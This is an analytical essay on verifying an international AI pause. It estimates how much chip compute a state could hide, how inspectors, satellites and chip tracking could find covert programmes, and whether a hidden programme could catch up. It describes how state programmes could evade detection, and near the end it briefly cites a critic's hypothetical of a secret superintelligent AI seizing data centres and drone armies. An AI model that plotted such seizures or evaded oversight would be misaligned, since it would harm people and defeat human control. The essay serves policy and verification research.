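These five cases are also a biased sample, because someone eventually disclosed each one. GCHQ chose to publish its history, and the biological programme became known through defectors and the collapse of the Soviet state. Historians can't count the programmes that are still secret, so the seventeen years the biological programme went before its first defector may not be unusually long.

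## How much computing power could be hidden, and how would it be found?

To hide an AI programme, a state has to hide its chips. The best evidence of how many it could obtain unnoticed comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers still supply them. Like the smugglers, a government preparing to cheat on a pause agreement would need to acquire and move chips without leaving a clear record, but it would have to get past treaty inspectors as well as export officials.

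### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. If the highest figure is right, China got most of its AI computing power from smugglers.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the researchers estimated the total from each end of the trade. At the export end, they listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or gone to China. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. They guessed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which would imply a total of about 1.1 million. But some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China. After allowing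 for this, they got a median estimate of 530,000.

At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They also assumed dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade, while the final users arrange the rest themselves. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. The published estimate combines this estimate with the one from the export end, giving more weight to the export end.

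The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses. The researchers based the detection rate of one quarter partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They give its upper limit as 80 per cent in the main text and 60 per cent in a note. Their model of the dealers follows an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so it's not surprising that the two totals are compatible. The lower end of the range is better supported because it is close to the total of the known cases, though most of those cases remain unproven in court.

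Two of the cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Large schemes are sometimes discovered, but often after many of the chips have gone.

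Hiding chips in breach of a treaty would in one way be harder than smuggling them, because a covert programme couldn't advertise. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly, and reporters found the dealers by looking openly too. But a covert programme's government could requisition chips from companies that already had them, and an American programme wouldn't need smugglers.

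### Chips hidden from an agreement

The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group assumed that China would be competent at diverting chips and the United States at enforcing Plan A.

The group presents its model in a supplement on covert projects. Its members' posts and other people's summaries give other figures, which don't obviously agree. The scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, but a reader of the supplement quoted a median of 1.5 million. Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors could track down all but 1.5 per cent of existing chips. This percentage can be compared with the other figures because the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at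 the start of 2029.

| Estimate | H100e | Share of world AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China through 2025, median | 660,000 | 3% in 2025, 0.3% in 2029 |
| Hidden by a diversion begun a year early, 80% range | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median quoted by a reader | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Left over if inspectors find 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

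The scenario's figure and the quoted median both fall within the range. A scenario describes one outcome, which needn't be the median. A member of the group also explained that the 1.5 million doesn't allow for detection, which may account for some of the difference. The 3 million is slightly above the range and looks like a cautious upper limit. According to the group, its members had different intuitions about these figures and remain quite uncertain.

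The smuggling figures make the range look plausible. Smugglers had probably brought in 660,000 H100e by 2025, which would be only 0.3 per cent of the world's computing power in 2029, even if all the chips still worked. A state could therefore reach the middle of the range without doing much better than smugglers already have. But if enforcement stayed as poor as it was up to 2025, and 3 per cent of the world's computing power went missing again, that would be 6 million H100e in 2029.

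At the rate used earlier, 500,000 H100e would pass MIRI's upper training threshold in under half an hour, but they would be hard to hide in one place. Each H100 needs 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so half a million would use 500 to 750 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Newer chips would use less electricity for the same work, but the programme would still need a very large secret site or many small ones.

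### Following the chips

Inspectors could most easily control chips that have not yet been made. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Governments could stop production at any plant where this was impossible. A factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complicated to build in secret.

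Astral Codex Ten calls control of the chip supply easy and notes that something like it already exists. The smuggling figures suggest this is too optimistic about existing chips. Present controls cover sales from American companies and their partners, but weaken once a buyer resells the chips. Under an agreement, Chinese factories would also have to admit foreign auditors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, so their confidence applies only to specialised AI chips.

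Sales records show who bought a chip but may not show where it is now. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to others, some of them unknown. Epoch has found the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips. Governments should be able to do better, since Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, whereas an agreement could make sellers open their customer records. The AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5 per cent depends on that kind of access.

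Public records show only a small part of the illicit trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched about six months of Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the value in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are more useful for showing the routes that chips take than for counting the chips.

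Under an agreement, each state would first declare its chips and data centres. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with sales records and count the chips on site. Nvidia's check of Megaspeed was a small version of this, so the method works today wherever the owner lets inspectors in. Inspectors could find that chips were missing without knowing why, because chips also break, companies throw them away, and clerks make mistakes. With 200 million H100e in the world, a counting error of 0.25 per cent would equal the computing power of the covert project in *AI 2040*.

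The first count is therefore very important. If inspectors find every existing chip at the start and track all new ones, a covert programme cannot get any. If they miss some existing chips but still track all new ones, the hidden stock will shrink as chips break down and can't be replaced.

Inspectors could also track some chips remotely. A chip with a secret digital key can prove its identity by replying to a message from a nearby server. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second after the server sends the message, the chip must be within about 150 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This reveals the chip's general location without letting anyone into the building. However, someone who extracted the key could make another device reply in the chip's place. Inspectors would notice if a chip stopped replying, but they wouldn't know where it had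 gone, and the method doesn't work on older chips without a secure key.

American authorities already use a simpler form of tracking. They have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The trackers can expose a smuggling route, but they cover only shipments that officials already suspect.

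### Looking for buildings

Chips missing from the records still need a building, electricity and cooling. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how researchers at Epoch AI look for data centres by comparing satellite images with building permits and other local documents. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, and may miss smaller ones. A programme with 500,000 H100e would need at least 50 sites to keep each one under that limit.

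Searching for small sites also produces many false alarms. Suppose a country has 50 hidden sites among 100,000 buildings of similar size and power use. A method that detects 90 per cent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings would find 45 hidden sites but also flag about 1,000 ordinary buildings. Inspectors would have to visit more than 20 buildings for each hidden site they found. Electricity records could shorten the list, but factories also use a lot of power, and a cheating government could falsify the records.

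Even a very large site can escape attention if nobody is looking for it. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Chinese companies planned to install 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in a new facility in Xinjiang. None of the people Bloomberg interviewed who were familiar with American investigations had known about the construction. They also didn't know of any smuggling network that could supply so many chips to one place, and Nvidia doubted that the companies could do it. The companies might therefore have built the facility without obtaining the chips, and an overhead photograph can't show whether the chips are inside.

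Some people have suggested that a state could hide data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether someone could train a frontier model there on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run about once every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, such as by unplugging a connector or cleaning a fibre.

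Teague and colleagues found that a working underwater site would be hard to detect. Heat sensors would probably miss it outside shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would do only slightly better. Its construction would be much easier to detect. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables, and they can be tracked by their transponders. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide chips underground or in a building disguised as ordinary industry.

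Secret sites on land are also probably easiest to find during construction. Governments therefore have an advantage if they start looking before an agreement exists and keep old satellite images, so that inspectors can later ask what became of an unexplained building.

### Why researchers prefer to track chips

Several reports on verification from 2025 concluded that tracking chips was more promising than searching for secret data centres. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, gives one reason, that developers can't do without computing power. Inspectors can therefore track hardware as it moves or build controls into it. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to the activity that an agreement would limit, and they come from a few known factories, whereas a secret data centre could be almost anywhere.

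Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar conclusion by asking what happens as dangerous training runs need fewer chips. Inspectors could still track new chips, because they start at the factory and record each chip separately. They could also still monitor declared sites, though at greater cost. The search for hidden sites would fail first, because smaller sites look more like other buildings and there are more buildings to check.

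Public results could make this failure happen sooner. Suppose that some dangerous capability requires a site with 10,000 H100e when the agreement begins, about the smallest that satellites can detect. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year and all the improvements become public, a covert programme would need only about 1,300 H100e after five years. At the historical rate of threefold a year, it would need about 40. This calculation favours the cheater, since some methods work less well at small scale. Even so, published algorithms could make a covert programme harder to find as well as more capable.

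Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on the same model, also makes it harder to find a programme by its buildings. Chips in an ordinary training run constantly exchange updates to the weights, so engineers keep them close together, connected by very fast links. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the other groups' changes. A newer version cuts the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar quality, according to Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic. He points out that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by watching large data centres, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

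Clark describes tests on models with billions of parameters, which are small by frontier standards. But if the method works for larger models, a covert programme could use many sites, each too small to attract attention. Chip tracking would be less affected, because it doesn't depend on how many buildings the missing chips are in.

Spreading out also carries risks for the programme, because each site needs staff, deliveries and electricity. If each of 50 sites had a 1 per cent chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance that inspectors would find at least one would be 39 per cent. They might then find others by following the network connections, suppliers or staff. A state would have to weigh a small risk of discovery at each of many sites against a large risk at a single site.

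### Watching declared data centres

A cheater might also use chips that everyone knows about. Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to check that nobody was running a forbidden training job alongside permitted work, or splitting a large job into smaller ones to stay under a threshold.

Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can confirm that the chips are present and that nobody has rewired them. Sensors can measure the chips' power use and the data passing between them, which gives a rough idea of the work they are doing. Chips could also report on their own activity, and inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures together would be enough, mainly because inspectors who still had doubts could insist on turning the chips off.

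Governments could send inspectors and cut the power today, but the methods that would let permitted work continue are less mature. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to take one or two years to get ready. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington has urged the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. A full halt would be easier to verify at first than a managed slowdown, because checking that a chip is off is simpler than checking what it is doing.

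### Informants and inspections

Engineers, builders and suppliers might notice a site that chip records and satellites miss, and an agreement could protect those who report it. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications or look for researchers who have disappeared from public life. MIRI argues that its proposed agreement would make large covert projects hard, in response to the common objection that countries would cheat.

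States already gather this kind of intelligence, but no one can say how well it would work against a covert AI programme. Other governments waited seventeen years for a defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme. Investigators might find a large AI programme sooner through its equipment, but a small site leaves fewer traces.

Intelligence agencies often can't show others their evidence without exposing its source. A challenge inspection would help, because inspectors could check the suspected site themselves. They might find the chips, or the power supply and cooling equipment for chips that someone had removed. The method depends on having good grounds for suspicion and arriving before the other side has removed the evidence. Moving a few racks of chips takes much less time than moving a power station or a uranium plant. No AI agreement yet gives anyone the right to make such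 an inspection.

A refusal would also be hard to interpret. A government might turn inspectors away because it was hiding a training run or because the building contained unrelated military secrets. If governments could always refuse on security grounds, a cheater would put its chips in a military building. But few governments would let a rival inspect any building the rival chose.

### The conflict between transparency and security

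The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict helps explain why arms control is rare. A state may be willing to limit its weapons but unwilling to admit inspectors, who could learn how to defeat it. Its rival won't accept limits that nobody can check. If no inspection can satisfy the rival without endangering the inspected state, they can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

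An inspector in an AI data centre might see model weights, customers' data or military work. A complete list of sites could also be used as a target list in a war. Plan A's openness about algorithms would help a little, because companies would have fewer methods to hide, but the weights and any military use of them would remain secret. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political problems with detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons, and hopes that research done now will reduce the security risks of verification.

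Researchers have proposed ways to check a data centre without reading its contents. In one design, the company computes a digital fingerprint of its model and data at each stage of training. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. The inspectors later choose some stages at random, and a computer inside the site repeats those stages and checks whether the fingerprints match. The inspectors learn only the result of that check, so the weights and data never have to leave the building.

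Random checks can deter cheating without covering everything. If inspectors repeat 1 per cent of the stages, a company that falsified 100 stages would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and one that falsified 500 would have more than a 99 per cent chance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar argument using a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a cheater wants above all to stay hidden. Inspectors can leave some secret computation possible as long as the cheater expects to lose more from getting caught than it could gain.

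These designs still depend on the checking equipment, and each side would worry that the other had tampered with it to hide violations or steal secrets. Even a perfect design would protect secrets only at sites where the equipment was already installed. It would not protect a state's secrets during a challenge inspection of an undeclared military site, which is where a covert programme would most likely be. Turning chips off and checking that they stay off would reveal much less, but nobody could use the chips.

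### Detection over ten years

Because a covert programme might run for a decade, inspectors would have many chances to find it. If they have a 10 per cent chance each year, and each year is independent of the others, the programme has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first year. Its chance of surviving all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of detection each year, it falls to about 11 per cent.

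| Chance of detection each year | Undetected after 5 years | Undetected after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

Fairly weak monitoring could therefore be effective if it continued for long enough. But for a 90 per cent chance of finding a programme within ten years, inspectors would need a chance of about 21 per cent each year. Nobody has measured the actual annual chance of detection. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very likely detect a covert project as large as the one in its scenario. It is more confident about 2040, because it expects lie detectors and private methods of checking AI systems to have improved by then.

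The calculation is probably too optimistic if the chances of detection in different years aren't independent. A site hidden from satellites this year will probably be just as well hidden next year. Suppose that half of all covert programmes are careless and have a 20 per cent chance of detection each year, while the other half are so well hidden that inspectors never find them. On average, inspectors still have a 10 per cent chance of finding a programme in the first year. But after ten years 55 per cent of the programmes would remain undetected instead of 35 per cent. Nine in ten of those would be well hidden, so another decade of the same searches would find very few of them.

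Several detection methods used together can still miss hidden computing power if they all fail for the same reason. A site with few staff and few chips is harder to find by satellite and also has fewer people who might inform on it. A government that falsifies its sales records can falsify its electricity records too. Inspectors would gain more by adding a different kind of method than by repeating a search that has failed.

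The chance of detection can also rise over time, because staff may retire or defect, and investigators who find one supplier may be able to trace earlier deliveries. Epoch AI says that catching smugglers often reveals their past shipments. A covert programme that has stayed hidden for five years may therefore still be discovered through evidence it left behind, but it will already have had five years to do its research.

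## Could a covert programme catch up or pull ahead?

A covert programme that stays hidden for ten years can improve its algorithms by reading what others publish and by doing its own research, but the others may be improving theirs too. A simple model can illustrate how these improvements combine. Most of its inputs are guesses, so its results aren't forecasts, but it shows which guesses matter most.

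### A model of the chase

Let g be the yearly growth in the efficiency of permitted algorithms, in natural logarithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Let f be the leak fraction, and let v be the pace of the programme's own research as a share of the permitted pace. If the programme never discovers anything it could have read, its efficiency grows each year by

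(f + v) × g

The other parties' efficiency grows by g, so the programme gains on them only if

v > 1 − f

The AI Futures Project guesses that 67 per cent of progress would leak under total research transparency. To keep pace, the covert team would then have to make a third as much progress on its own as the whole permitted field. That share rises to 53 per cent under filtered transparency and 86 per cent under algorithmic security. Even a third would be hard for a few hundred people working in secret.

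The bar rises if the other parties add chips and the programme can't. If their stock grows by h a year, also in logarithms, the programme gains on them only if

v > 1 − f + h/g

Suppose the permitted chips double every year, so h is about 0.69. If permitted algorithms improve threefold a year and the leak fraction is 67 per cent, the covert team would have to work at 96 per cent of the pace of everyone else combined to keep up. If the algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to work at 204 per cent of that pace. These figures support Kokotajlo's claim, in the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

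### Drawing level and reaching a danger

A full halt gives a covert programme its best chance of drawing level, because the others stand still. In *AI 2040*, about half of the world's 200 million H100e do AI research at the start of 2029, so a programme with 500,000 H100e would have 0.5 per cent as many research chips as the others. Suppose a halt then freezes the others' chips and algorithms and leaves nothing new to read. The programme needs algorithms 200 times more efficient to draw level, which takes

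ln 200 / (v × 1.10)

years, where v is now a share of the pace before the halt. That comes to about 48 years if v is 10 per cent and 16 years if it is 30 per cent. Extra chips shorten the wait less than one might expect. With 3 million H100e, the programme would need to become 33 times more efficient, which would still take 32 years at 10 per cent.

These figures are for matching what the others could do if they resumed work, but the programme might overtake their existing models much sooner. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, 500,000 H100e could repeat that training in a little over a day at the rate used earlier. Frontier models will presumably be much larger by 2029, but the programme could train for months while the others' training chips stood idle. It might then have the world's best model but still be far weaker than its rivals in everything needed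 to build the next one.

Now suppose the programme wants a fixed capability that needs 1,000 times its present effective compute, whatever its rivals achieve. The table shows how long this takes if permitted algorithms improve threefold a year and the programme's chips stay the same.

| Leak fraction | Own research at 10% of the permitted pace | Own research at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing published or leaked | 63 years | 21 years |
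| 14% | 26 years | 14 years |
| 47% | 11 years | 8 years |
| 67% | 8 years | 6 years |

At 10 per cent, a 67 per cent leak brings the dangerous capability forward by about 55 years, but the programme still falls further behind the lead. In those eight years the permitted field improves its algorithms nearly 8,000-fold, while the programme improves its own 1,000-fold. If the programme began with a 200-fold disadvantage in effective compute, the gap grows to about 1,600-fold, even if the permitted field adds no chips.

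Every method the covert programme copies brings the fixed danger closer, but its rivals already have that method. An honest party that looked only at its lead over the programme would therefore think it was getting safer during those eight years.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

All these times depend on the threefold rate. RAND, an American research organisation, also describes a roughly threefold annual gain in effective compute from better algorithms. MIRI took its figure from Ho and colleagues, and RAND may have relied on the same work, so their agreement isn't strong evidence for the rate.

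The studies described earlier give slower rates when averaged over the years they cover. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 3,360-fold gain over the same period, or 2.1-fold a year. Patel and Han found a gain of 1.57-fold a year in small experiments.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years to 1,000-fold, nothing published | Years to 1,000-fold, 67% leak |
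|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and RAND | 3 | 63 | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, average for 2012 to 2023 | 2.5 | 76 | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 94 | 12 |
| Patel and Han, small scale | 1.57 | 153 | 20 |

The programme's own research runs at 10 per cent of the permitted pace in every row. The low rates probably understate what a programme with hundreds of thousands of chips could gain, because Gundlach et al. and Patel and Han both found slow progress specifically at small scale.

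An agreement can also deliberately slow permitted research. Suppose regulators limit it to a 1.5-fold gain a year, while the covert team ignores the limit and continues at 10 per cent of the old threefold pace. If 67 per cent of permitted progress leaks, the covert team takes 18 years to reach the 1,000-fold gain instead of eight. Kokotajlo argues similarly that slowing the United States today would also slow China, because Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress.

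But slowing permitted research makes the covert team faster relative to everyone else. If it works at 10 per cent of the old permitted pace, it is working at 27 per cent of the new one. A team working at 30 per cent of the old pace would reach 81 per cent of the new one, well above the 33 per cent it needs to gain on the others' algorithms. Starting from a 200-fold disadvantage, it would catch up in about 27 years if the others added no chips. If they increased their chips by more than about 22 per cent a year, it would never catch up. A managed slowdown therefore protects the honest parties' lead only if they keep building data centres, which would make a later race faster if the deal collapsed.

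Regulators may not be able to slow algorithmic progress that much. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one critic doubts that they could slow it more than twofold. The critic imagines an Indian company that, with a lenient regulator's approval, publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use. Some academics sense that the model is also smarter, though the benchmarks don't show it, and complain that the paper is too vague for anyone to reconstruct the method fully. By the time an understaffed American agency raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied something like it, and no government thinks the missing details are worth a diplomatic fight. If the pace fell only by half, to about 1.7-fold a year, the covert team in the example would reach its 1,000-fold gain in about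 14 years.

The model also leaves out sudden leaks. RAND warns that the theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could save an adversary years of work, and that insights can get out through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. Leaks matter most to a slow team. If someone gave the programme two years' worth of the leading companies' unpublished methods after a halt began, a team working at 10 per cent of the old pace would gain what it would have needed 20 years to discover. A halt on new research therefore also has to protect the unpublished research that existed when it began.

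### Can researchers replace chips?

So far v has been an assumption. Its real value depends on how well a team can substitute people, or AI systems that do people's work, for missing chips. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is near zero, research needs people and chips in fixed proportions, and extra people without chips achieve almost nothing.

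*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other (σ) in frontier AI research. The result depends on how one models experiments. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. The alternative model accounts for experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow, and its estimate of σ is about zero. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on research compute and wages, and don't claim to have settled which model is right.

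The two results imply very different research capacities for a covert team. Suppose it has 0.5 per cent of the others' research chips and 10 per cent as many researchers. If nothing can replace chips, its research capacity is 0.5 per cent of theirs. If people and chips are perfect substitutes and count equally, its capacity is the average of the two shares, 5.25 per cent.

A small team should make more progress per unit of capacity than a large field, because researchers in a large field often chase the same ideas. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of capacity, v would be 7 per cent with irreplaceable chips and 23 per cent with perfect substitution. Isolation might halve either figure. On these assumptions v lies between about 3.5 and 23 per cent, so the 10 per cent used above is a middling value and 30 per cent is optimistic for the cheater.

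Under a halt, with no new public results to read, a 1,000-fold gain takes about 180 years at the low end of this range, 3.5 per cent, and 27 years at the high end, 23 per cent. With a 67 per cent leak at the threefold rate, it takes nine years at the low end and seven at the high end. Whether people can replace chips therefore largely determines how long a halt would remain effective, but it matters little if nearly everything is public.

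The estimate of v might be too low, because the historical pace came from companies with fewer chips than the permitted field would have in 2029. A programme with 500,000 H100e could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about nine hours at the rate used earlier, so it would have more hardware than the companies that made much of that progress. But by Barnett's figures, the compute needed for a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a stock of chips that was very large for research in 2023 may be only modest by 2029.

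Duplication pulls the other way. Suppose the covert team's discoveries are a random sample of what the permitted field also finds. At a leak fraction of 67 per cent, two-thirds of its discoveries would then be things it could have read anyway, and only the rest would add anything. Its yearly growth would be

(f + v × (1 − f)) × g

This exceeds g only if v is more than 100 per cent, whatever the leak fraction, so the covert team would have to outperform the entire permitted field to gain on it. A sensible team would avoid some duplication by working on problems that others neglect or that regulators have forbidden. If a halt holds, nobody else publishes, so this kind of duplication disappears.

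Chips also wear out. The critic who doubted the regulators believes most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half fail every five years, a programme that can't replace them would lose about 13 per cent of its chips a year. Under a halt, a team working at 10 per cent of the old pace makes its algorithms only about 12 per cent more efficient each year, so its effective compute would slowly shrink. With a 67 per cent leak at the threefold rate, it would still reach the 1,000-fold gain in about ten years. The failure rate is a rough guess, and a programme could run its chips gently or keep spares, but tight control of new chips would protect a halt more than it would protect an open slowdown.

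### If AI does the research

The assumption that v is constant may also be wrong, because AI systems could take over the covert team's research. As the team's algorithms improved, the same hidden chips could do more of this work, which might improve the algorithms even faster.

Whether a covert programme could catch up or pull ahead depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better software increases the amount of research that AI can do, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) compares these two effects using a number called r. When r is above 1, the growth in research labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress speeds up. The paper uses estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research.

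These estimates also show that the 63-year figure is too simple. It assumes that a team of fixed size keeps up a steady pace even though ideas get harder to find. Let E be the team's efficiency relative to its starting point, and keep the assumption that pace rises with the square root of research capacity. If people do all the research, their pace falls in proportion to

E^(−1/(2r))

and a 1,000-fold gain under a halt takes between about 180 and 370 years, starting from 10 per cent of the old pace. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and its capacity grows in proportion to E, the pace instead rises in proportion to

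E^((1 − 1/r)/2)

and the same gain takes between 31 and 48 years. A team that started at 30 per cent would need only 10 to 16 years. Full automation could therefore turn a programme that would probably fail within anyone's lifetime into one that could succeed during a long halt.

The fast figures assume that experiments never slow the AI researchers down. If Whitfill and Wu's near-zero σ is right, the extra AI labour would add little without more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone designing a halt, because a covert programme would be adding AI labour without new chips.

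Some research tasks may still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some that AI can do and some that only humans can. If people had to do a tenth of the work, one step after another, and AI did the rest instantly, the team would work at most ten times as fast as before. A covert programme would benefit from each further task that AI learned to do, since trusted staff are scarce. By design, the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a programme with few chips could use all that labour.

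Automating AI research should add to the advantage of the parties with more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research labour is growing about 25-fold a year, because effective training compute grows tenfold and the compute for running models grows 2.5-fold. A covert programme with a fixed stock of chips would get only the growth that comes from better algorithms, which is threefold a year if every improvement leaks. Over five years its AI labour would grow 243-fold, compared with nearly ten million-fold for developers who kept adding chips at the present rate. The open parties' AI labour would grow more slowly than that under Plan A, because the agreement caps them, and wouldn't grow at all under a halt.

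A covert team might try to use the open parties' AI models to do its research. Under Plan A, people everywhere could use very capable models through permitted data centres, so the team could send research questions to those models and keep its own chips for experiments. The AI Futures Project expects the monitoring of those data centres to make this very hard to do unnoticed. The monitoring would probably catch thousands of AI agents working on a new training method, but it would be less likely to catch a researcher who occasionally asked for help with ordinary code.

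### Would it take more than a decade?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project claims that a state hiding 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. One reader calculated that superintelligence would arrive in about 2044 in the branch of the group's scenario where China runs a covert project.

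In the scenario, the pause begins in 2030, and without a deal the racing companies would be expected to build superintelligence by 2031. The reader was baffled that a covert project, which can read almost every new algorithm, would take more than ten years to finish that one year's work. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project would have much less of it. In the group's model, the covert project has about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

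The simple model gives a similar result. Suppose the missing year would have increased a leading company's effective compute tenfold, the current annual rate according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. To make up for both that factor of ten and its thirtyfold shortage of chips, the covert programme needs algorithms 300 times more efficient. If permitted research improves algorithms 1.5-fold a year, 67 per cent of that progress leaks, and the programme's own research runs at 10 per cent of the old pace, this takes 15 years, so a programme starting in 2030 would finish in about 2045.

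The result is close to 2044 partly by luck, because other plausible inputs give quite different dates. If permitted algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the programme would need only about seven years. If its own team worked at 30 per cent of the old pace and the permitted pace stayed at 1.5-fold a year, it would need between nine and ten. A programme that trained its final model for a year, where a company would have taken three months, would need only a quarter of the chips, and a 75-fold gain in efficiency instead of a 300-fold one. That would take about 11 years, plus the longer training run. However, if AI were doing most of the companies' research, the last year before superintelligence might be far more productive than an ordinary year, and the covert programme would then have more progress to make up.

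"More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable central estimate if permitted algorithms slow down, but it isn't a safe minimum, and the AI Futures Project doesn't treat it as one. One member of the group estimates a roughly 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and a chance of more like 50 per cent that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken by then. Those figures make a collapse of the agreement the larger worry, though a 10 per cent chance of covert success would alarm most governments.

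The group is less sure about a halt. In the discussion of the scenario, one of its authors imagines governments dismantling the chip industry and a covert project with 100,000 chips still improving its algorithms by "an OOM or two" (ten- to a hundredfold) between 2030 and 2040, which leaves it a few years from fully automating AI research. In the simple model, the team would have to improve its algorithms at 21 to 42 per cent of the historical pace with no new published research to read. That is mostly above the range estimated here for a team with five times as many chips, so the project would probably need unusually good researchers or a lot of help from AI. The author says it isn't obvious how such a case would go.

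The value of a lead is also disputed. The same author thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have powerful AI, but might gain a lot in a world that had given up advanced chips. A critic argues the opposite. Under Plan A, a secret AI smarter than any other could plan the seizure of a few per cent of the world's enormous data centres and use an existing robot economy and drone army. In a world without these things, the AI's owners would first have to build factories. Both arguments seem right but incomplete. A covert programme is less likely to get ahead under Plan A, but if it did, it could do more with its lead.

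The timing of the agreement may matter as much as its design. A member of the AI Futures Project says covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement begins when AI can already automate coding, or later. The scenario's agreement starts about a year before that point, which the group thinks is early enough, although an earlier start would be better.

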